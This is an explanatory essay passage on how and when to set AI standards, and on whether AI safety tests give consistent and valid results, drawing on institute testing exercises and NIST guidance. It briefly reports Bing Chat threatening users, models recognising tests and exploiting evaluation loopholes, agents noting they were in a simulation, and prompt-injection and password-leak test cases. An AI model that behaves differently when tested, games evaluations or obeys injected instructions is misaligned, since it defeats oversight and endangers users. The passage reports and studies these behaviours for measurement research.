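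Users of a standard may fail to move to a better one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). Each firm would gain from a new standard if the others adopted it too, but no firm knows how keen the others are. A moderately keen firm waits for someone else to go first, and if every firm is only moderately keen, nobody moves, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. It disappears if the firms have the same preferences and know it. Talking to each other helps firms that want the same outcome, but it can make the inertia worse when they disagree. In a 1986 paper, they showed that the opposite mistake is also possible, with new users rushing to a new technology and stranding those who bought the old one.

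These models fit some AI standards much better than others. A protocol that lets different companies' AI agents work together becomes more useful with each company that adopts it, as does a format for recording where an image came from. The assumptions of Arthur and of Farrell and Saloner hold reasonably well in both cases, and an early mistake could last. The models fit risk-management standards less well, because a company gains little directly when a competitor follows the same one. Lock-in can still occur because auditors train on the standard, buyers write it into contracts, and regulators refer to it. Benchmarks fall somewhere in between, since a laboratory that reports a score on a familiar test can compare itself with everyone who has already used it.

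A legislature can overcome excess inertia by setting a date on which everyone must switch. That removes the problem of who goes first, but not the cost of switching.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge linked the two problems in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change its course cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

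This argument assumes that knowledge grows over time while control declines. With AI, the loss of control is already well advanced in some respects. Over one billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026). Knowledge has grown less steadily, because a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next. However, society gets some fresh chances to act early, because each new kind of system, such as agents, starts with few users and few settled practices.

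Collingridge advised society to favour decisions that are easy to correct and to watch for signs of error after making them, rather than always to act early. A committee following this advice would consider how hard a mistake would be to undo as well as how likely it was.

### A worked threshold

A hypothetical example shows how much the cost of undoing a mistake matters. A committee has a draft standard that would save society 5 units a year if it is right. If it is wrong, it would cost 3 units a year, plus another 10 to replace. The committee can publish now or wait for two years of research that would reveal whether the draft is right.

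After two years everyone will have the correct standard either way, so only those two years and the cost of replacement matter. Waiting yields nothing during that time. Publishing a correct standard now yields 2 × 5 = 10. Publishing a wrong one loses 2 × 3 = 6 and then 10 for the replacement, or 16 in all. If p is the chance that the draft is right, publishing now is better when:

10p − 16(1 − p) > 0

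This gives p > 16/26, or about 62%. If replacement is free, a wrong standard loses only 6, and the threshold falls to 6/16, or about 38%. A committee that is 50% confident in its draft should then publish instead of waiting, even though the draft is no more likely to be correct.

More generally, let b be the yearly benefit of a correct standard, h the yearly harm of a wrong one, R the cost of replacement and T the years of research. The threshold is:

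p = (hT + R) / (bT + hT + R)

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Situation | Loss or gain that changes | Publish now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | – | 62% |
| Replacement is free | A wrong standard loses 6, not 16 | 38% |
| Research takes five years, not two | A correct standard gains 25; a wrong one loses 25 | 50% |
| Half of the companies ignore a wrong standard | A wrong standard loses 8 | 44% |
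| Nobody replaces a wrong standard for ten years | A wrong standard loses 30; waiting gains 40 over the decade | 88% |
| Companies entrench their own practices during the wait | Waiting costs 10 | 23% |

The row on ignored standards applies only to voluntary ones. If a law made the standard compulsory, the threshold would return to 62%.

The last two rows both involve lock-in but support opposite conclusions about waiting. In the first, companies stay with a wrong standard for the whole decade even though replacing it would be worthwhile, as in Farrell and Saloner's model, so the committee needs to be almost certain before it publishes. In the second, companies spend the two years building around their own practices, and moving them to the correct standard afterwards costs 10 units. Waiting no longer leaves the choice open, so a draft with a one-in-four chance of being right is worth publishing.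 Lock-in is therefore a reason to wait only if companies won't become locked into something else in the meantime.

The example also assumes that research can reveal the correct standard. If only use can reveal it, as in Pindyck's two-stage project, and the correct standard would then be useful for another five years, those years would be worth 25 units. Even if the first version was wrong and lost 16 units, the committee would gain 9 overall, whereas it would gain nothing by waiting.

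Real decisions are more complicated than those in the table. A standard is rarely entirely right or wrong, and a committee can publish the sound parts first. Nobody has measured the cost of replacing an AI standard. Systems may also stay off the market until a standard can cover them, as some would prefer. Waiting would then prevent harm but delay benefits. The figures in the table are therefore no guide to any actual standard. They do show that the right decision can change even when the answer to "is the science ready?" does not, so a committee needs to ask other questions too.

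### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The same disagreement arose over legislation. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) responded to the debate over the bill in September with *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, and that significant legislation without a clear understanding of those risks may do more harm than good.

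Their case is strongest on marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds beyond that of existing technology. If a search engine gives a would-be criminal the same help, restricting the model imposes burdens and prevents little. A rule can also be based on the wrong quantity. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that US and European policies applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, although no solid evidence supported those thresholds.

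They still wanted government action, including more research on risks, more transparency from developers, early-warning systems and reports of harm after release. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous capability, to candidate responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will arise could still agree on what to do if it does. A standards committee could do the same by deciding in advance which test results would trigger a stricter requirement.

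Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days after the article appeared, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed at the time that many of those making such calls were critics of the bill. It took them to be implying that policy should not address catastrophic risks until there was evidence for them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to them, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident.

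Some harms are also harder to detect. Developers can easily train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, but the model may still subtly associate the group with worse qualities. A policy of waiting for clear evidence will tend to address the open hostility and miss the subtler associations. Rare disasters pose a similar problem, because the record looks good until one happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

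Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests spent decades calling for more research before any action, in wording much like that of some recent arguments about AI. They also object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that it did not list. An update in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Such ties are a good reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't refute it. Its resemblance to arguments that tobacco companies once made doesn't refute it either, because sometimes the evidence really is too weak to justify action.

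A more specific worry is who controls the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US AI policy, discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain influence over decisions by supplying large amounts of complex information. Waiting for evidence may strengthen their position, but publishing a standard early does not solve the problem, since most members of the committees that would write it come from industry.

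### Rules that produce evidence

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules can supply the missing knowledge.

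They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the measures in place and five partly in place. The United Kingdom had one, a government AI institute.

The harm a badly chosen computation threshold can do depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the developer may not release the model, a bad number could do serious damage. If the developer has to register the model, the main harm is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. Casper and colleagues consider that burden practically negligible compared with the risks.

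Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that 15 requirements together are a heavy burden. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, which is a better answer for large companies than for small ones. The second is that gathering information now will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be shielded from facts about the products it uses.

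Whether a low-cost rule is worth adopting early also depends on how much a good version would save. Suppose a badly designed reporting rule costs 0.5 units a year, plus 1 unit to replace. If a good version saves 5 units a year, the formula above gives a threshold of 17%. If it saves only 0.5 units, the threshold rises to 67%, higher than in the original example. A reporting rule is therefore a good early bet only if people use the reports.

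The distinction carries over imperfectly to technical standards. A performance standard with a pass mark for dangerous capabilities works much like substantive regulation, and a standard format for incident reports works like process regulation. A process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to classify, because it requires a company to keep records but adds little to public knowledge if nobody outside the company sees them. Casper and colleagues' argument depends on whether outsiders can examine the results.

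Companies also have an incentive to write nothing down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help an opponent in court. They argue that a duty to document, combined with outside scrutiny, would reverse this incentive, because courts and the public could compare developers' safety practices.

Regulators can't compare incident counts from two companies that define an incident differently. Some standards therefore have to come before the evidence, because they determine how people collect it. This exception to the rule that science should come first covers definitions and report formats, but not limits on what counts as safe.

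### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not rank the two dangers. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to its writing group, so people on each side of the dispute can evidently accept this description.

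According to the report, reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because AI models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This weakens the case for waiting. In the option models, waiting brings better information, but if AI models get better at recognising tests faster than researchers get better at designing them, a committee could know less about some risks after two years than it did at the start. The same problem is also a reason not to write today's tests into a standard that will take years to revise.

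Meanwhile, companies are developing their own practices. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. This resembles the last row of the table, where private practices become established while standard-setters wait. It is not known whether these practices would be hard to change, but a policy document that a company updates every year is much easier to replace than an interface on which thousands of products depend.

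The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, puts more weight on the danger of delay, because by the time the scientific evidence policymakers need is clear, it may be too late to act on it. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait. That is sound advice where harm would be irreversible. It is less helpful for deciding what a rule should require, and a government that hurries can still adopt a useless one.

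### Joining early and publishing early

The argument for acting early predates the current generation of AI systems. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) urged AI researchers to engage with standards bodies "sooner rather than later". ISO committees were already working, mainly on market efficiency, and IEEE committees mainly on ethics, but leading AI research organisations that worried about the technology's risks were absent. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledged in its charter that sharing research on standards was important, but treated this as something for the future.

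Cihon expected standard-setting to become more contentious over time, as it had in telecommunications, and thought that early agreement on modest matters could make later agreement easier. For the ozone layer, for example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 set up cooperation on research without limiting any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. The convention was easy to adopt and would have been easy to abandon, so it required less certainty than the limits did.

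This is an argument for joining committees early, not for publishing standards early. An expert on a committee can help it identify missing research or persuade it to wait. Because drafting is slow, a committee that starts only when the science is settled will publish well after that. NIST's advice and Cihon's are compatible because drafting and research can go on at the same time, as long as the committee is willing to hold back a draft that the research does not support.

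### Whether interpretability is too young for guidelines

A recent proposal applies these arguments to mechanistic interpretability, one of the least settled areas of AI research. The field tries to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour by studying its internal parts. It falls under explainability, which NIST placed in the tier that needs the most foundational work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls on the field to begin developing guidelines for checking its experiments. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both explanations were partly right, but that the methods behind them had made them impossible to compare.

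An imaginary audit of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks illustrates the idea. Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of the model responsible. They run the model on an original description and on an altered one without the key symptoms, then copy the activity of a single component from the original run into the altered run. If the model labels the case "urgent" again, the component appears to matter.

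The researchers in the example measure success by the probability of the word "urgent". The auditors instead compare the model's score for "urgent" with its score for "non-urgent", and find that several components that looked important have little or no effect. For example, patching a component might raise the probability of both labels from 20% to 30%. This makes "urgent" more likely, but brings the model no closer to choosing it over "non-urgent". The rest of the study is sound, but its central claim fails. A guideline telling researchers to check their results with the second measure would have caught the mistake without requiring any new science.

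Lan and colleagues discuss the main objections to their proposal, including that the field is too young and that formal rules could therefore restrict methods and discourage exploration. They answer that they want to start with open discussion and drafts that anyone can challenge, and that nobody should rely on the guidelines until they have been tested in practice. They argue that early attempts would be imperfect but would reveal disagreements, and that if the field waits, its research may become too large and varied to organise later.

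This reply succeeds mostly by narrowing the proposal. The objection applies to binding rules, while Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidance that researchers can revise at any time. Such guidance takes almost no effort to replace, so by the reasoning of the worked example, they need less confidence to introduce it. They cite a precedent from biology, the 2001 MIAME guideline, which specified what researchers must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, so that others could interpret and compare the results.

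The other objection is that methods change so quickly that guidelines for them would soon be useless. Lan and colleagues answer that general approaches such as activation patching are likely to last, much as good programming habits have outlived individual software tools. The analogy is plausible but not strong evidence, since the paper they cite for activation patching dates only from 2022. Their case is stronger for checks that don't depend on a particular method, such as repeating an analysis with different random starting points or trying it on a network with scrambled weights. An explanation that still appears to work on the scrambled network is probably an artefact.

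The guidelines may not stay easy to revise. Lan and colleagues hope that professional auditors will draw on them and that they will inform regulation. Once auditors have trained on a guideline and companies have designed their experiments to pass it, changing it will take more work and stronger evidence than when it was a draft on a discussion page.

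## Experiments on whether AI tests give consistent and meaningful results

The usefulness of a performance standard depends on the quality of its test. If two laboratories get different results for a company's system, it can pass at one and fail at the other. Reproducibility is the extent to which laboratories agree when they apply the same test to the same system. A reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing. Two people with a tape measure will agree on a man's height, but his height is a poor guide to how well he plays basketball. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

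Researchers can check both by experiment. They have done so for a number of AI tests since NIST published its plan in 2024.

### How other fields compare laboratories

Food chemists, for example, check a method by having many laboratories use it on the same material. A coordinator divides a batch of milk powder into portions and sends them to a dozen laboratories, each of which measures the fat content several times by the same written method. ISO 5725, the international standard for such studies, splits the variation in the results into two parts:

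σ_R² = σ_r² + σ_L²

Here σ_r is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of repeated measurements within one laboratory. σ_L is the spread between laboratories, and σ_R is the overall spread of single results from different laboratories.

If σ_r is 0.3 units and σ_L is 0.4, then σ_R is 0.5. Two single results from different laboratories will differ by less than 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 units about 95% of the time, so a buyer and a seller whose results are one unit apart have no reason to accuse each other of a mistake. If the spread is too wide for the purpose, the organisers look for the cause, tighten the written method and repeat the study.

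AI testers have one advantage over food chemists because they can copy an open model exactly. But an AI test has many settings, and a written description can easily leave some unspecified.

### Three institutes test one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes an early attempt to compare different institutes' tests of the same model. In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

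| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap on GSM8K to differences in how long they let the model's output run and how their software extracted the final answer. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the software accepts only "42" and the model writes "42 apples", or if the length limit cuts off the output before the model states its answer.

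If a standard had set a pass mark of 95%, the same model would at first have passed in the United States but failed in Singapore and the United Kingdom. After debugging, it would also have passed in Singapore but still failed in the United Kingdom by 0.2 points, which is less than the 0.6-point margin the British team reported.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. The teams reported margins of only 0.3 and 0.4 points for their scores, so the difference due to prompting was more than twenty times either margin.

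The mathematics result is fairly encouraging because the missing piece was a specification, which a drafting committee can supply without new science. But the teams found the problem only because they could read each other's code, and a standard would have to settle such details beforehand. The network did some of this in its second exercise by agreeing on prompts for the cybersecurity tests in advance. According to its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this shortened the review afterwards.

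This pilot is still the closest of the network's exercises to a classical comparison between laboratories, and it had only three participants. In the next two exercises, the institutes mostly divided the work instead of all doing the same work. The later results are therefore more informative about scoring, language and settings than about how much results vary between laboratories.

### Who marks the answers

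A model can refuse or comply in many different words, so software cannot grade a safety test by comparing two numbers, as it can with a mathematics problem. Testers therefore often use a second language model, known as a judge, to grade the answers.

The network's second exercise, in early 2025, compared a judge with human graders. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable across languages, and 73.7% of the other's.

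The judge's verdicts differed from the humans' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In a French test, the prompt told the model to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge marked the secret as safe.

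The Japanese institute published full counts for one set of 400 prompts, so readers can calculate how much the choice of grader changes the pass rate.

| | Acceptable according to humans | Acceptable according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 319 of 400 (80%) | 359 of 400 (90%) |
| Model 2 | 370 of 400 (93%) | 389 of 400 (97%) |

The judge accepted 40 of the 81 Model 1 answers that the humans rejected, and 19 of the 30 such answers from Model 2. It never rejected an answer that the humans accepted. All its errors therefore raised the score, and adding more prompts would not cancel them out. The true disagreement may be larger, because the human graders could see the judge's verdicts while grading.

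Human graders are also an imperfect reference. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on and the English grader did not. Canadian graders pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry did not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Translation can also change what a prompt asks for. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent.

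Grading is harder still for AI agents, which take a series of actions with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third exercise, which tested two agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Depending on the language, one AI judge's grades differed from the human graders' in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's differed in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%, and concludes that AI judges cannot yet reliably replace human graders for these tests.

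Some of these disagreements were clear mistakes by the judge. One task asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Other disagreements came from unclear rules. The human graders thought an agent had failed if it started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, but some judges did not. The graders also had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), who ran a follow-up test on data leaks, likewise say that differing opinions about a task and its context may cause inconsistent grades. More capable judges should make fewer clear mistakes, but they cannot settle what the rules should be.

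### How settings change an agent's score

In another part of the third exercise, British, Australian and European Union testers examined the hacking skills of two open models, labelled E and F. In each puzzle, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text on a computer system. Seventy-nine puzzles came from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 from a harder one called Cybench. The agents normally tried each puzzle ten times.

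Repeating the test without changing anything often gave a different result. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so with 39. The score therefore depends on how testers combine the attempts. An agent that solves a puzzle in three of ten attempts scores 30% if they take the average, but 100% if they require only one success. A committee might prefer the average if it is worried about accidents, or count any success if it is worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

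The testers then changed one setting at a time. The most important was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39%, while Model F's results barely depended on it. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models.) A standard that fixed one temperature for every model would therefore favour some models over others.

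Other changes had less effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce added almost no successes. Removing one of the agent's tools lowered scores only slightly, because the agents could usually find another way to do the task. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered Model E's Intercode score from 67.5% to 62.0%, but across all the runs, changing the prompt had no statistically significant effect.

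Faulty test environments also affected the scores. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Agents could still solve many of these puzzles another way, so the faults did not cause every one of those failures, but they may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

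The choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and about 11% on Cybench, although both benchmarks are supposed to measure hacking ability. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a success rate above 50%, Model E would need them based on its Intercode result but not its Cybench result.

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use, which weakens any standard based on that test. In the network's exercise, a few agents wrote that they were in a simulation.

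### What a 90% pass mark can tell apart

Even a perfectly run test is uncertain, because it contains only a sample of the cases a system might meet. Suppose a standard requires a system to handle 90% of cases safely and the test has 200 items. For a system whose true rate is exactly 90%, the standard error, which measures how much the score varies from one sample of items to another, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021

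On a 200-question test, the score of a system with a true success rate of 90% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of its scores will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, of the true rate, which means between 85.8% and 94.2%. Testers therefore cannot tell whether a system that gets 172 to 188 answers right has a true rate above, below or equal to 90%. A score of 171 or lower is good evidence that the true rate is below 90%, and a score of 189 or higher is good evidence that it is above.

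| Number of items | Standard error | Scores that cannot be told apart from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 points | 85.8% to 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 89.2% to 90.8% |

The simplest rule would be to pass every system that gets at least 180 of the 200 items right. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would pass only about 56% of the time. One with a true accuracy of 87% would pass about 12% of the time, but its provider could raise that chance to about 32% by running it on three versions of the test and reporting the best result.

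A stricter committee could demand 189 correct answers so that almost no system below the mark would pass, but then a system with a true rate of 95% would fail about three times in ten. More items would reduce both kinds of error, but the number needed grows quickly. A tester would need roughly 1,700 items to have an 80% chance of showing that a system with a true rate of 92% is above 90%. If that is too expensive, the committee has to make a value choice between passing some unsafe systems and failing some safe ones.

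The network's agent tests had 156 tasks for each combination of model and language, which gives pass rates near 50% a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent and that the grader marks them correctly. If 50 of the 200 items are rewordings of one another, the test provides much less information than 200 independent items would. Grading errors can matter even more. In the Japanese data, the judge raised one model's score by ten points, more than twice the margin for a 200-item test. A longer test would have narrowed the margin but not corrected this error.

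### Whether tests measure what they are named after

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of these problems. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, the latest from 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut that to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

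| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper did not define the property it set out to measure | 22% |
| The definition was contested (among papers that gave one) | 48% |
| The items came only from data that happened to be easily available | 12% |
| The paper gave no evidence that the benchmark measures the property | 47% |
| The paper used no uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results | 84% |

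Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. How a test's items were chosen can also limit what its scores mean. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test may also be good even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity. The survey shows how rarely benchmark developers had checked validity, not how often the benchmarks were wrong.

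In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. Rankings from benchmarks that measure different properties should agree less.

The safety benchmarks often failed the first of these checks, because rankings on tests meant to measure the same property were only weakly related. Among the capability benchmarks, reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests, so the two kinds may not measure separate abilities. In some cases, two benchmarks agreed more when they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a subject.

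Two bias tests can both be good even if their results are only weakly related, because "bias" may cover several things that have little to do with each other, such as stereotyped hiring advice and a readiness to write racist jokes. In that case, a standard should name the kind of bias it means, since a single "bias score" would hide important differences between them.

BBQ, a well-known bias test, asks questions about short scenes involving people from different social groups. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. They add that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a commercial model. If a standard relied on BBQ, a developer might be able to pass by making a model better at reasoning without making it less biased.

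A test that gives meaningful results for people may not do so for AI models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with personality questionnaires in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Such a questionnaire might ask people to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and reverse the scoring for some of them, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards being outgoing. Suppose half the statements are reversed and a model answers 4 to every statement. Its reversed answers count as 2, so its average is 3. Human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model appears to have a normal human personality even though its answers don't depend on the content of the statements.

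Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for measurement invariance before they transfer a test from people to models. A test has this property if people and models with the same level of a trait give the same pattern of answers. If they do not, the score means something different for the model, or the trait does not exist in it.

The network's agent tests had a similar problem. Model B followed malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which graded the Farsi answers, suspected that the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected safety in Farsi to fall as the models improved. A certificate based on that score would have counted a lack of skill as safety, and it could have become misleading with the next version of the model.

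### A ready test and a useful standard

These experiments all examine whether a test is ready for use in a standard. They can reveal that two laboratories disagree, that a judge is too lenient or that a bias score reflects reasoning. None compares the harm done by AI systems with and without a standard, so they cannot show that a standard built on a good test would reduce harm. Developers might train their models to pass the test and neglect what it leaves out. They might also ignore the standard, or use a certified model in a setting the test didn't cover.

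The two questions are easy to confuse because people often talk about AI tests as if they were already standards. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that this language gives tests an authority they have not earned. A company that sells AI can design a benchmark alone, without the consensus that a formal standard needs, and use the result in its advertising. Abdu and Jacobs worry that the people who write the tests will replace public authorities in deciding which systems are safe enough to use.

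Their criticism is about how people use tests, so it would apply even if every test were reproducible and valid. Better measurement would still help the public authorities they have in mind, because those authorities cannot set a sensible limit on something nobody can measure.

### Whether explanations can be trusted

Doubts about explainability techniques were already several years old when NIST put explainability in its least-ready tier in 2024. One such technique, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its decision. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which similar-looking maps appeared even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

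Explanation methods also contradict each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared several popular methods and found that they often identified different features as the most important for the same prediction. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between the methods. Research on the internal parts of language models has the same problem. In 2026, Lan and colleagues described studies of a single mechanism that contradicted each other.

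A standard could require a company to use a specific explanation method, and an auditor could easily check compliance. But if another method would have given a different explanation, a rejected loan applicant would learn very little about the real reason for the decision from the required method.

A standard that instead required a correct explanation would be hard to enforce, because testers have no agreed way to tell which explanation is right. A standard for testing explanation methods looks more realistic. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden habit and count how often a method reveals it. They would also have to count false alarms and find out whether planted habits are easier to detect than ones that arise on their own.

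### NIST's guidance on benchmark tests

NIST has begun to turn these lessons into advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models automatically, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. No final version is known. In July 2026, the international network, by then renamed NAAIMES, published guidance that builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the initial draft.

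NIST (2026) reported in February that network members, companies and technical organisations had reached a preliminary consensus on good practice at a meeting the previous December. The resulting document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent testers who use existing benchmarks. It includes advice on most of the problems that the experiments uncovered.

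| Problem | Advice |
|---|---|
| Laboratories score answers differently | Always use the same criteria and graders when comparing models |
| Prompts and settings change the score | Keep them fixed or adapt them to each model, depending on the purpose, and record every change |
| Judge models make mistakes | Check their grades against human grades on a representative sample |
| The test has too few items | Work out in advance how many are needed |
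| Models have seen the questions in training | Keep questions or answers private |
| The test measures something else | Define the property precisely and justify the choice of tasks |

The advice on prompts serves two conflicting goals. To find the most a model can do, testers should adapt the prompt to that model, as the American team did with SQuAD2.0, but to get results that others can repeat, they should use the same prompt for every model. A standard for dangerous capabilities would probably need adapted prompts, because an attacker will also look for the prompt that works best. It would then have to specify how much effort testers must put into finding that prompt, or a careless tester would certify more models as safe than a thorough one.

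The guidance also leaves some of the hardest decisions to the tester. For example, it recommends comparing judges with human graders but sets no limit on how much they can disagree. A standard would need such a limit, because a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the answers is little use for enforcing a 90% pass mark.

NIST AI 800-3, a separate report on statistics, recommends analysing benchmark results with generalised linear mixed models, which account for some questions being harder than others. NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and says it often measures the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques. According to the abstract, the method can also estimate how difficult each question is and show where the variation in results comes from. Testers could use the difficulty estimates to find questions that nearly every model gets right,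 since these do little to distinguish between models.

NIST has started a programme to deal with leaked questions by testing models on data they cannot have seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text. Hidden questions make it harder to train for the test, but outsiders have to trust NIST that the questions are good.

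The biggest gap concerns agents and safeguards. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people do a task. For agents, it refers testers to AI 800-2 and other documents. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers offered NIST their findings on how reliable agents are. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance.

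## Histories of standards in computing, telephony and forensic science

Most AI standards are too new for anyone to know how they will turn out. Older standards have had decades to succeed or fail, and in several cases the records show what the drafters knew at the time.

### Password rules written without passwords

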